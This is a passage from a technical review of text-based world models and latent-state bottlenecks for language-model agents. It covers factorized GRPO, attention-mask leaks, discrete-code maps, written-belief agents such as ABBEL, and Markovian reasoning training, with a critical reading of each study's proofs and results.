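$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2, so their advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes the words of the first response more likely and those of the others less likely.

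Ordinary GRPO trains one continuous response to one prompt. If that prompt contained the history, the model would still have it in context when writing the prediction and could bypass the text state. Gao and colleagues therefore developed factorized GRPO, which starts a new prompt at each stage.

### A tree of samples

Each training example is one recorded step, consisting of a history, an action and the observation that followed. The model writes four candidate states from the history, four next states from each candidate state, and four observations from each next state, for a total of 16 next states and 64 observations.

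Only the observations receive a reward directly. Each next state gets the average reward of its four observations, and each encoded state gets the average reward of its four next states. An encoded state's score therefore depends on 16 predictions, which reduces the influence of any single lucky one.

The model compares each text only with its siblings, the other texts that it wrote from the same prompt. There are 21 such groups: one of encoded states, four of next states and sixteen of observations. If one encoded state omits the key, all the predictions that follow from it will probably be worse. But its four next states all inherit the omission, so comparing them with each other doesn't penalise the transition for it. The encoded state scores below its siblings that mention the key, so training corrects the encoder.

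*d-TreeRPO* (2025) uses the same upward averaging and sibling comparisons for language models that produce text by repeated denoising. Unlike *d-TreeRPO*, Factorized GRPO changes the prompt between levels, which keeps the history out of the later stages.

The comparison works only if the siblings differ. If none of the four encoded states mentions the key, the comparison can't show that mentioning it would have helped. The method therefore depends on a model that already writes a reasonable state some of the time.

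### The reward terms

The main reward, $R_{\text{obs}}$, is the F1 score between the facts in the predicted observation and those in the true one. A rule-based parser extracts both sets from the text. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.5\,R_{\text{obs}} & \text{if a state has an invalid format,} \\ R_{\text{obs}} + 0.1\,(R_{\text{sup}} + R_{\text{dedup}} + R_{\text{abl}}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

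A valid state is a list of facts with no duplicates. Each argument of a fact can be at most three words long in one game environment and eight in the other.

The support reward, $R_{\text{sup}}$, depends on how many of the facts in the predicted observation also appear in the states. If $\text{Cov}(s, o)$ is the fraction of the facts in $o$ that $s$ contains, then

$$R_{\text{sup}} = \text{Cov}(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) + \big(\text{Cov}(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) - \text{Cov}(s_t, o_{t+1})\big).$$

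If the predicted observation has four facts, of which the next state contains three and the current state one, the reward is $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$. The term compares the state with the model's own prediction, so it still rewards a state that shares the prediction's errors. As written, it also penalises the encoder slightly when the current state already contains facts that will appear in the next observation, because $\text{Cov}(s_t, o_{t+1})$ enters with a minus sign. This probably matters little because the weight is small.

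The deduplication reward, $R_{\text{dedup}}$, is the fraction of pairs of facts that neither repeat nor contradict each other, according to a separate language model.

For the ablation reward, $R_{\text{abl}}$, the training procedure deletes each fact from the next state in turn and decodes again. A fact counts as necessary if removing it lowers the F1 score by more than 0.05, and the reward is the fraction of facts that are necessary. This shortens states but discourages memory. While the agent is in the corridor, deleting "key in top drawer" doesn't change the next observation, so the fact counts as unnecessary even though the agent will need it later. Gao and colleagues recognise this risk and use the reward only late in training. Their observation reward doesn't protect such a fact either, because it scores only one step ahead.

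### Does accurate prediction prove that the state is sufficient?

The case for strict mediation rests on Gao and colleagues' Proposition 1: if a strict model's predictions match the true probabilities after every history and action, its state must be sufficient. This is because a strict model can't make different predictions from the same state.

This is correct when each history always produces the same state. But the proposition also covers encoders that sample the state at random, and it fails for those encoders. The following counterexample is not in the paper.

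Suppose the next observation is heads or tails, and heads has probability 1/2 after history A and 1/4 after history B. The encoder reads the history, samples "heads" or "tails" with the correct probabilities, and writes that word as the state. The decoder copies the word. Averaged over the encoder's samples, the model gives heads exactly the correct probability after each history.

The state is still not sufficient, because the simulated toss is independent of the real one. If the state is "heads", the real outcome is heads with probability 1/2 when the history is A and 1/4 when it is B, so knowing the history still improves the prediction. If A and B are equally common, the history gives about 0.049 bits of information about the outcome, while the state gives only about 0.003.

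In their proof, Gao and colleagues correctly note that the encoder must treat the two histories differently. They then infer that the histories must lead to different states, but in the example both histories lead to the same two states, and only the frequencies differ.

A deterministic encoder repairs the claim, and Gao and colleagues use one in evaluation, where the model always writes its most likely text. Their Proposition 4 offers another repair that also covers random encoders. It defines the prediction error as

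$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

and proves that

$$I(o_{t+1}; h_t \mid s_t, a_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

The average runs over the sampled states as well as the histories, so each state has to support the right prediction on its own. The coin-tossing model fails this test because, after the state "heads", it gives tails a probability of zero, although tails is at least as likely as heads. The divergence is therefore infinite. If the decoder instead gave the best probabilities it could infer from each word (heads about 42% of the time after "heads" and 35% after "tails"), $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.046 bits, which is exactly the information that the state lacks.

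Proposition 4 is therefore the better justification for strict mediation, and it still holds when the predictions are only approximately right. However, neither the training reward nor the evaluation measures $\varepsilon$. Both compare one predicted text with one true text. Suppose the key is in the drawer with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.7 after another. Predicting that the key is there earns the highest expected score after both, so using a state that doesn't distinguish the histories doesn't lower the expected score. A high F1 score under strict mediation is good evidence that the state supports the most likely prediction, but it can't establish that the state preserves the probabilities.

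### How errors grow in a rollout

A strict model takes a state and an action as input both in training and in a rollout. Gao and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3 that its one-step error is the same in both, whereas a leaky model that relied on real observations in training has to rely on its own predictions in a rollout. The strict model's advantage is smaller than it sounds, because after the first step its states come from its transition stage rather than the encoder. It therefore also receives inputs unlike those in training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

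Gao and colleagues bound the error in a strict model's state with an argument like the one in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the encoder's error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{enc}}$ and each transition adds at most $\eta$, the state error after $m$ steps satisfies

$$Z_m \le L_S^m\, \epsilon_{\text{enc}} + \eta\,\frac{1 - L_S^m}{1 - L_S}.$$

The constant $L_S$ limits how much a transition can enlarge an existing error. With $L_S = 0.5$, a transition at least halves the distance between any two states. Setting $\epsilon_{\text{enc}}$ and $\eta$ both to 0.1 gives these bounds:

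| Effect of a transition on existing errors | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Multiplies them by 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.08 | 11.3 |

When transitions shrink errors, the total levels off. When they enlarge errors, it grows geometrically, just as it does in Gao and colleagues' bound for a model that works from the history,

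$$E_m \le \epsilon_H (1 + L_H)^{m-1},$$

where $\epsilon_H$ is the one-step error and $L_H$ limits the effect of an error in each earlier predicted observation. With $\epsilon_H = 0.1$ and $L_H = 0.5$, this bound is about 2.6 after nine steps, well below 11.3. Strict mediation reduces the rollout to a single chain of states, but it doesn't make the transitions shrink errors, and Gao and colleagues say so.

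A transition that shrinks every difference between states also erases information the model needs. Suppose two states differ only in whether the key is in the drawer. If the transition halved the distance between them at each step, only 1/512 of the difference would remain after nine steps in the corridor, and the decoder could hardly distinguish them. To retain this information, the transition must preserve the difference, but it will then preserve a mistake about the key equally well. The reassuring version of the bound therefore rules out the kind of memory that a latent state is meant to provide.

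Gao and colleagues suggest $1 - \text{F1}$ as a distance between lists of facts, but the argument for the bounds requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and $1 - \text{F1}$ doesn't. The list {a} is at distance 1/3 from {a, b}, which is at distance 1/3 from {b}, yet {a} and {b} are at distance 1. Edit distance, which they also suggest, would work.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up from largely the same group, tested how a mistake in the state affects predictions. They used CEO-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a company and each step is one week. After encoding, they inserted a false fact into the state, a recurring loss of $5,000 a week, and gave the predictions of four business figures a score out of 100. In the model that updates its text state step by step, as the June design does,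 the false fact lowered the score by 8 to 14 points at every horizon from one step to ten. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect.

So the damage didn't shrink as it would with $L_S = 0.5$. This doesn't cleanly measure $L_S$, because a weekly loss should affect the company's cash more over time if the model treats the loss as real. But it fits the point about memory, since the model carried a false fact forward as it should carry a true one.

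### Data and baselines

Gao and colleagues used two environments. TextWorld generates cooking games with 1 to 12 rooms and recipes of 1 to 5 ingredients, and ScienceWorld has 30 types of elementary science task. They recorded 2,726 TextWorld games and 600 ScienceWorld episodes, using players that ranged from expert to random, and held back 439 of the games and 60 of the episodes for testing. The model receives only the text of each observation, but the researchers can read the simulator's full state.

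They measured predictions by the F1 score of the facts in the observation. For states, they compared the model's list with the facts that the game engine needs to write the next observation. This target is exact but narrow. A state that correctly records the key while the agent is in the corridor loses precision, because that fact isn't needed for the next observation.

Gao and colleagues compared the strict model with three others, each trained at the same sizes of 0.5, 4 and 32 billion parameters. The first predicts directly from the history and received only supervised training. The second, the leaky model, has the history in its prompt and writes the state, the next state and the observation in a single response. The third is a strict model with a continuous latent state, trained with an ELBO as in PlaNet and Dreamer.

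### Predictions and states

The table gives F1 scores for the hardest observations, which take at least four facts to describe in TextWorld and at least thirty in ScienceWorld.

| Data and model size | Predictions, history only | Predictions, leaky | Predictions, strict | States, leaky | States, strict | Gain in states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5B | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 30% |
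| TextWorld, 4B | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 | 21% |
| TextWorld, 32B | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 | 25% |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5B | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 46% |
| ScienceWorld, 4B | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 | 57% |
| ScienceWorld, 32B | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 | 50% |

The TextWorld results are more convincing. The leaky and strict models predict about equally well, but the strict states are 21% to 30% better. This is what we would expect if the leaky model got some of its facts from the history instead of its state. The gains shrink to between 5% and 9% when easier observations with two or three facts are included.

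The 57% improvement that Gao and colleagues report in their abstract is harder to interpret. In that case the leaky model's predictions are also far worse, at 0.356 against 0.728, whereas a model that bypasses its state should still predict well. The leaky model also does much worse than the history-only model, although both can read the same history, so something other than a bypass must have gone wrong. One possible cause is the format, since the leaky model has to write two long lists of facts and an observation in one response, and the lists are longest for these observations.

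On ScienceWorld, the two larger strict models far exceed the one-step accuracy of the history-only model, which was meant to be an upper limit. The strict models have no information beyond what the history contains, so the difference presumably comes from training. Unlike the history-only model, they were trained with reinforcement learning on the F1 score.

The 4B strict model on TextWorld scores 0.614 for its predictions and only 0.329 for its states, yet everything it predicts about a particular game has to come through those states. The state score must therefore miss useful information, perhaps because the model words a fact in an unexpected way or because extra facts lower the precision. A leaky state that scores 0.271 may also hold more information than its score reflects.

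Gao and colleagues' worked example doesn't illustrate a bypass either. The player has just walked from a bathroom into a corridor and looks around. The leaky model's state places the player in the bathroom, and the model predicts a description of the bathroom even though its input history includes the corridor. Its prediction matches its incorrect state, whereas a model that bypassed the state would have used the history and predicted the corridor. The strict model correctly predicts the corridor, but it adds a light bulb that isn't there, and its state lists the cookbook as fried.

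The strict model with a continuous state did worse than the text version at nearly every setting, and scored 0.503 on the hardest TextWorld observations at 4B. Both models block the bypass, so blocking it is evidently not enough to produce a good state. But the comparison doesn't show that text is better than vectors, because the two models also differ in how they were trained and in how much their states can hold.

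### Rollouts and the effect of the rewards

In the rollout experiments, the models predicted up to nine steps ahead. These are the scores for the 4B models:

| Data and model | Predictions after 1, 5 and 9 steps | States after 1, 5 and 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, history only | 0.728, 0.600, 0.505 | – |
| TextWorld, leaky | 0.693, 0.549, 0.433 | 0.290, 0.201, 0.106 |
| TextWorld, strict | 0.729, 0.608, 0.570 | 0.305, 0.277, 0.210 |
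| ScienceWorld, history only | 0.793, 0.728, 0.654 | – |
| ScienceWorld, leaky | 0.695, 0.636, 0.678 | 0.502, 0.251, 0.218 |
| ScienceWorld, strict | 0.788, 0.792, 0.775 | 0.536, 0.482, 0.418 |

Gao and colleagues' headline 98% gain for rollouts is the rise in the TextWorld state score after nine steps, from 0.106 for the leaky model to 0.210 for the strict one. The gain is well outside the margin of error, but 0.210 is still a low score, and the percentage is large mainly because the leaky model's score is so small. The strict model's advantage in predictions over the history-only model is less certain on TextWorld, where the difference between 0.570 and 0.505 is about one and a half standard errors. At 0.5B parameters, the strict model's state advantage after nine steps is within the noise in both environments.

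The leaky model on ScienceWorld shows the clearest sign of a bypass. Between one step and nine, its state score falls by more than half, while its prediction score barely changes. The strict model shows a similar pattern, but its state score falls by only about a fifth.

It is tempting to credit all of this to strict mediation. Gao and colleagues' own ablation makes that doubtful. They trained the 4B strict model on TextWorld with the observation reward alone and then added the other terms one by one:

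| Rewards | Predictions after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0.733 | 0.494 | 0.408 |
| + valid format | 0.685 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| + support | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.541 |
| + deduplication | 0.729 | 0.607 | 0.562 |
| + ablation | 0.729 | 0.608 | 0.570 |

With the observation reward alone, the strict model scores 0.408 after nine steps, slightly below the leaky model's 0.433 and clearly below the history-only model's 0.505. Most of the strict model's states in this version have an invalid format. Requiring valid states makes the predictions worse. The support reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement, adding about 0.2 after nine steps. The last two terms change the accuracy by less than the margin of error, but they shorten the states from about 1/24 of the history's length to about 1/58.

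The support reward also matters for the comparison of states. It rewards the model for putting the facts of the predicted observation into its state, which is very close to what the state score measures: how well the state matches the facts behind the true observation. Gao and colleagues say they trained the leaky model with "standard GRPO" but don't specify which rewards it received. If it received only the observation reward, the strict model's higher state scores could come largely from the support reward.

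Training a leaky model with all the same rewards would show whether rewarding the content of the state is enough to make its states as good as the strict model's. This is possible because the leaky model also writes states and observations that the parser can compare. Even if its states were as good, the decoder could still ignore them, so the experiment should also swap states between histories.

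### Beyond the two game environments

Wang and colleagues compared text states with history-based prediction in a wider range of settings, using 4B models throughout. Besides ScienceWorld and CEO-Bench, they used Jericho, a collection of text-adventure games such as *Zork*. They also tried a new transition in which the model reads the encoded state and the full list of planned actions, then lists in one response only the facts that each action will change. An ordinary program applies those changes, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole state at every step. In the table, higher scores are better for ScienceWorld and CEO-Bench, but the Jericho figures are the average error in the predicted game score, so lower is better.

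| Model | ScienceWorld, 1 and 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 and 10 steps | Jericho, 1 and 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, step by step | 94.5, 73.7 | 92.5, 70.3 | 0.22, 4.69 |
| History, all steps at once | 97.0, 79.6 | 89.0, 74.8 | 0.25, 3.07 |
| Text state, step by step | 93.3, 85.4 | 92.2, 72.2 | 2.59, 4.07 |
| Text state, list of changes | 96.4, 89.4 | 93.8, 81.7 | 1.28, 2.20 |

On ScienceWorld, the step-by-step text state is slightly worse than the history after one step and much better after ten, which supports the June results. On CEO-Bench, the choice between them makes little difference. Averaged over horizons, the step-by-step text model scored 81.2 before reinforcement learning and 81.8 afterward, against 81.1 for the step-by-step history model.

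Strict mediation can reduce accuracy. In Jericho, the text-state model's error in the game score after a single step is about twelve times the history model's. The observations include the current score, so a model that can read the history only has to copy it and add any points just earned. A strict model has to write the score into its state and keep it there, and it apparently often fails to. Removing the history therefore hurts one-step accuracy in some environments but not in others.

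Listing changes worked better than rewriting the state in all three environments. It also made the model less sensitive to the false statement about the weekly loss, which lowered the model's score by 3 points after one step and by almost nothing after ten. Wang and colleagues interpret this as robustness to errors. But a state is useful only if predictions depend on its content, and a model whose predictions are barely affected by a false statement might be just as unaffected by an unusual true one. Inserting a surprising but true fact and checking whether the predictions improve would distinguish robustness to errors from insensitivity to the state.

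The follow-up also shows how much the method depends on the model's training before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first trained their model on examples written by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, keeping only those that led to good predictions. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score on CEO-Bench from 83.5 to 84.9. Without the examples, the same reinforcement learning reached only 61.1, and 29.0 at ten steps. When a model rarely writes a useful state, the sibling comparisons provide little training signal.

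### Cost and limitations

Factorized GRPO takes 1.58 times as long per training step as the ordinary GRPO that Gao and colleagues used for the leaky model, mostly because the model generates about three times as much text. For a 4B model, 1,000 steps take 90 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for the leaky model and 5 for supervised training from the history.

Gao and colleagues list several limitations of their work. The encoder has to summarise the whole history in one attempt, and the later stages can't restore anything it misses. The rewards depend on a program that extracts facts from text. Such a program is easy to write for a game with standard phrasing but much harder to write for ordinary prose. They suggest that another language model could do the extraction, but they haven't tested this.

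Both of their environments are artificial, and they measured only states and predictions. Wang and colleagues extended the tests to other simulations but also left planning for future work. So it is still unknown whether an agent that plans with these text states would act better than one that plans from the history.

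## Attention masks, discrete codes and written summaries as bottlenecks

Gao and colleagues kept the history away from the decoder by starting a new prompt at each stage. If the history, the latent state and the prediction are all in one transformer input, the designer has to use an attention mask to stop the prediction from attending directly to the history. Other designs replace the history with a code from a small fixed set or with a written summary. Any of these methods can prevent the bypass, but the model may still learn a poor state or use a good one poorly.

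### Drawing the mask

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in its input. In each layer, the vector at position $u$ takes in a weighted average of information from other positions. A mask $A$ determines which positions can contribute. Up to a scaling constant in the exponents, the weight that $u$ gives to $v$ is

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{A_{uv}\, e^{q_u \cdot k_v}}{\sum_w A_{uw}\, e^{q_u \cdot k_w}},$$

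where $q_u \cdot k_v$ scores how relevant $v$ is to $u$. If $A_{uv} = 0$, the weight is exactly zero.

Here is a mask for two history tokens, two summary tokens and one answer token. Each row shows what that position can read.

| | History 1 | History 2 | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | yes | – | – | – | – |
| History 2 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Summary 1 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
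| Summary 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Answer | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary language model would have "yes" in the first two cells of the bottom row. Removing them blocks the direct route only if the mask applies in every layer. If the first layer used an ordinary mask, the answer position could copy "key in top drawer" from the history into its own vector and keep it through the later layers.

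Information from the history can also reach the answer through a third position, even when the mask stops the answer from attending to the history directly. Suppose the designer puts an action token between the summary and the answer, and lets that token attend to everything before it. In the first layer the action token attends to the history, and in the second the answer attends to the action token. Separators and formatting tokens can cause the same leak.

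To check for such leaks, delete the rows and columns of the summary positions and call the remaining mask $B$. In a model with $L$ layers, the history can bypass the summary if

$$(B^L)_{\text{answer},\,\text{history}} > 0,$$

because this entry counts the chains of at most $L$ permitted reads that connect the two. In the table above, the answer can then read only itself, so the entry is zero. With the careless action token, two layers are enough to make it positive. If the answer has several tokens, teacher forcing adds another source of information, since each token can read the true earlier ones, like the decoder of a text VAE.

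A mask can pass this check and still leave the state too large to be a useful summary. The answer tokens attend to the summary positions in every layer, so nine summary tokens in a 30-layer model provide 270 vectors. The state also grows if the model adds summary tokens after each part of the history and keeps them all visible. Later summaries then don't have to repeat earlier facts, as in Dreamer 4. For the model to carry forward a single state, the mask must also hide the older summaries.

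### A mask with a deliberate opening

Reasoning models write long chains of working, and a transformer normally stores vectors for every token. An earlier method, LightThinker, saves memory by compressing each finished step into nine memory tokens and discarding the step. The compression can lose details. In one example, LightThinker correctly calculates that a fairground ride costs 4 dollars, later retrieves the price as 8 dollars, and reports a saving of 42 dollars when the right answer is 6.

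*HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discards each reasoning step later, after the model has written the next three, and keeps only its memory tokens. The question and all the memory tokens stay visible, so the bottleneck applies only to earlier reasoning steps. A step's details can still outlast the three-step window, because the memory tokens of the next three steps can attend to the original step and store them.

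While a step is still visible, the model can read it directly and bypass the step's memory tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore compared three training masks. A strict mask hides every finished step from later steps. An open mask leaves every step visible to the next three, as in actual use. A hybrid mask leaves two randomly chosen steps visible in each training example and hides the rest. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with inference time relative to the top row.

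| Training mask | Recent steps visible in use | Accuracy | Peak tokens stored | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | yes | 68.8% | 1,264 | 1.00 |
| Open | yes | 66.9% | 1,836 | 1.47 |
| Strict | yes | 57.7% | 1,324 | 1.05 |
| Strict (LightThinker) | no | 62.9% | 1,115 | 1.02 |
| Hybrid | no | 63.3% | 1,208 | 1.06 |

The hybrid model loses 5.5 points when the window is closed, so the window supplies something that the memory tokens don't. But a model has to train with the window open to benefit from it. After strict training, making recent steps visible lowers accuracy by 5.3 points, even though it gives the model more information.

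The evidence that open training leaves the memory tokens undertrained is more indirect. The open model is only 1.9 points less accurate than the hybrid one, but it takes 47% longer. On the fairground problem it needed 37 steps, against 13 for the hybrid model, and kept going back to the question. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the compressed memory, which is plausible. A direct test would be to hide the recent steps from the open model and measure how far its accuracy falls, but their ablation omits that combination. With recent steps hidden, the hybrid and strict models do about equally well, so hybrid training doesn't seem to improve compression itself; its advantage is that the model learns to use both routes.

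Accuracy rose from 64.5% when each step stayed visible for one further step to 68.8% when it stayed visible for three, then fell to 67.1% and 65.6% for longer windows. These scores come from the same benchmarks as the main results, so the best setting's score may be slightly inflated.

With that setting, the Qwen model matches an uncompressed model's accuracy while storing 62% fewer tokens at its peak. It beats LightThinker by 5.8 points on average, but nearly half of that comes from a 10.6-point gain on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On a Llama model, the average gain is 2.7 points and the GPQA gain is only 0.5. HybridThinker is still leaky by design, which is reasonable when the aim is to save memory and nothing else has to work from the memory tokens alone.

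### Discrete codes and a map

A discrete code puts a definite limit on the size of the state. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) uses such codes for navigation. An agent walks at random through a 15 by 20 grid whose cells show only four different observations, like floor colours. One 4 by 4 patch appears twice, so the agent often can't tell where it is without its history.

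A transformer reads the colours and actions so far and outputs a vector $e_n$ before it receives the next action. The model replaces this vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes $d_k$, and a small network predicts the next colour from the code and the action:

$$k_n = \arg\min_k \lVert e_n - d_k \rVert^2, \qquad o_{n+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid d_{k_n}, a_n).$$

The prediction network can't read the history, so the model is strict. A choice among 1,000 codes carries at most about 10 bits, and it takes 8.2 bits to identify one of 300 cells. The code therefore has room for the agent's position and little else. An extra training term keeps the codes close to the transformer's outputs:

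$$\lVert d_{k_n} - \text{sg}(e_n) \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert \text{sg}(d_{k_n}) - e_n \rVert^2.$$

Here sg means that training treats the enclosed quantity as a constant, so one part moves the code and the other moves the output.

After training, Dedieu and colleagues counted how often each action led from one code to another and kept the frequent transitions as the edges of a map. For each test, they took a random walk of 300 steps between two points and used an ordinary shortest-path program to look for a shorter path on the map. The map error in the table measures how much the map differs from the true room, with zero for an exact match.

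| Model | Next-colour accuracy | Found a shorter path | Length compared with the shortest path | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times | – |
| Codes, predicting one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times | 0.53 |
| Codes, predicting three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times | 0.12 |
| Codes, also predicting the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 times | 0.12 |

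The model that predicts one step ahead has no bypass and is almost always right, but its state is nearly useless for planning. To predict the next colour, the code only has to record which colour each of the four actions leads to. There are at most $4^4 = 256$ such patterns for 300 cells, so some cells must share a pattern even without the repeated patch. The model can give those cells the same code without making its next-colour predictions worse, and the map then contains jumps between distant parts of the room. The corridor state that leaves out the key has the same problem. Three moves are enough to leave the repeated patch from any of its cells, so training a model to predict three steps favours different codes for the two copies.

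All three code models used the same planner, which makes this comparison convincing. The comparison with the ordinary transformer is less fair because the transformer had no map. Dedieu and colleagues instead sampled 100 random continuations and looked for one that reached the target. The transformer's low score may reflect the limits of random search more than what the model represents.

Noise also affected planning much more than prediction. With 10% of the training observations replaced by random ones, the three-step model predicted 99.1% of colours correctly and found a shorter path in 99.5% of problems. With 30% replaced, it predicted 93.9% of colours correctly and found a shorter path in 58.2% of problems.

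In simulated 3D rooms, models with a single code failed to train properly and predicted only 59% to 73% of observations correctly. With four codes in parallel, accuracy reached 99.8%, and the three-step model found a shorter path in nearly every problem. Several codes apparently make training easier, which fits the 2D rooms, where four codes cut the training steps needed for 98% accuracy from 8,300 to 4,000. More capacity probably isn't the main reason, because the four codes were almost copies of one another, and a simple classifier could predict one from the other three 99% of the time.

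### An agent that acts from a written belief

A text state has no fixed size, and its content can be anything the agent needs. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, replace a language-model agent's history with a written belief. At each step the agent updates the belief from its last action and the new observation, then chooses an action from the updated belief:

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t).$$

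Both prompts also contain the task instructions. Gao and colleagues' encoder receives the whole history, but ABBEL's update receives only the previous belief and what has just happened. If a fact drops out of the belief, the agent can recover it only by observing it again.

Lidayan and colleagues also ran a leaky version, in which the agent writes a belief but keeps the history. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning shows the bypass. In one game of Wordle, the belief already contained the pattern S_ART, but R1 went back to its earlier guesses and worked out the letters again. The researchers describe this as a strong tendency to ignore the belief whenever the history is available. They base this on reading traces rather than altering the belief, but it fits what we would expect of a leaky model. In games where removing the history didn't hurt R1's success rate, removing it reduced the reasoning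 tokens used to choose actions by 62%, and the total, including belief updates, by 24%.

#### Errors in the belief

Removing the history made the agents depend on their beliefs, including the wrong ones. Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on six games, with 40 tasks per game. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did as well without the full history as with it, but DeepSeek R1 and V3 generally did worse.

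R1 made one of its errors in a game of Mastermind where the secret code was 4518. It guessed 4517 and was told that three digits were in the right place and no others were in the code. Given its previous belief, this left three possible codes: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's reasoning cited feedback on an earlier guess it had never made, and its new belief kept only 4527 and 4537. The real feedback that could have exposed the mistake was no longer in the input.

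Some beliefs omitted the agent's own actions. In a customer-service game, when the customer answered "I'm not sure", the agent sometimes left its belief unchanged and asked the same question again. So a belief can include everything known about the fault and still not be enough for choosing the next action.

#### Grading the beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and added a reward for good beliefs. They first tested this on Combination Lock, a three-character version of Wordle, where a program can work out exactly which characters remain possible in each position. A belief earned a reward of one if it matched the program's answer and zero otherwise. Grading stopped after the first wrong belief in a game, so the agent wasn't penalised again for an inherited mistake. With this reward, ABBEL did about 20% better than the agent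 with the full history.

No program can compute the correct belief for most tasks. In ColBench, a benchmark for collaborative coding, the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions before writing a Python function. There, the researchers scored each new belief by how well it helped the model to reconstruct the latest observation:

$$\log p(o_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, b_t).$$

By Bayes' rule, this equals

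$$\log p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) - \log p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on the new belief. The score is high when the belief contains something that follows from the observation and wasn't predictable beforehand. It gives no protection to older facts, though. The previous belief is already among the inputs, so leaving an old fact out of the new one needn't lower the score. It also rewards irrelevant details of the observation. Only the reward for working code discourages these two faults.

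The revised version of the paper reports that ABBEL trails the full-history agent by 21% without grading and 8% with it, but no single measure in its results shows that change. The gap falls from about 12% to 8% in the share of hidden tests passed, and from about 20% to 9% in the share of tasks where the code passed every test. The reported figures seem to combine the starting gap from the second measure with the final gap from the first.

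The first version's results suggest that grading mainly speeds up learning. After 50 training steps, ABBEL passed 45.6% of the tests with grading and 38.4% without it, while the full-history agent passed 44.6%. After 100 steps, ABBEL passed 45.8% with grading and 46.6% without it, so the benefit of grading had disappeared. The full-history agent passed 52.6%. Each ABBEL figure averages only two training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

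The case for the written belief itself is stronger on long tasks. In another experiment, the agents trained on pairs of questions that required searching a document collection, and were then tested on up to 16 questions at once. On pairs, the full-history agent averaged 0.80 correct answers and ABBEL 0.73. On sets of 16, they averaged 3.63 and 3.44, a difference within the margin of error, while ABBEL's input and output peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 9,610 for the full-history agent. A penalty for long beliefs reduced ABBEL's peak to about 730 tokens without lowering its score on 16 questions.

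Short beliefs can still contain errors that are easy to miss. When the agent was asked whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than another, it recorded the answer for 110 West 7th Street in its belief.

### Predicting the answer from the reasoning alone

A model that reasons in writing can normally bypass that reasoning, because it can still read the question when it writes the answer. Markovian training, proposed by Viteri and colleagues, prevents this by having the model write its reasoning from the question and then predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the current state. As in factorized GRPO, the training signal for the written text has to come from a score for the final prediction.

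This guarantees that the text affects the answer. If someone changes a number in the reasoning, the model can't recover the original from the question. But it doesn't guarantee that the text shows how the model reached its answer. The reasoning could copy the whole question, letting the predictor solve the problem from scratch, though a length limit makes that harder. The text could also contain only the answer, which the model worked out internally before writing the first word. Such a text is a sufficient state for predicting the answer, even though it leaves out how the model reached it.

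### When the state is right and the predictor isn't

Closing the bypass should help most when the state captures a rule that applies beyond the training data. Suppose each task is a line $y = zx$ with its own slope $z$. A model receives some points on the line and has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. It could work out the slope, or it could interpolate from nearby points. Interpolation bypasses the slope and fails when the new $x$ is far from all the points it received, whereas the slope still gives the right answer.

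In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether forcing a model to infer such variables improves generalisation. They compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a strict model of similar size, in which a four-layer transformer compresses the examples into one vector and a separate network predicts from that vector and the new input. They trained both on problems including linear and nonlinear regression, classification, pattern puzzles from IQ tests, and predicting gene activity in cells.

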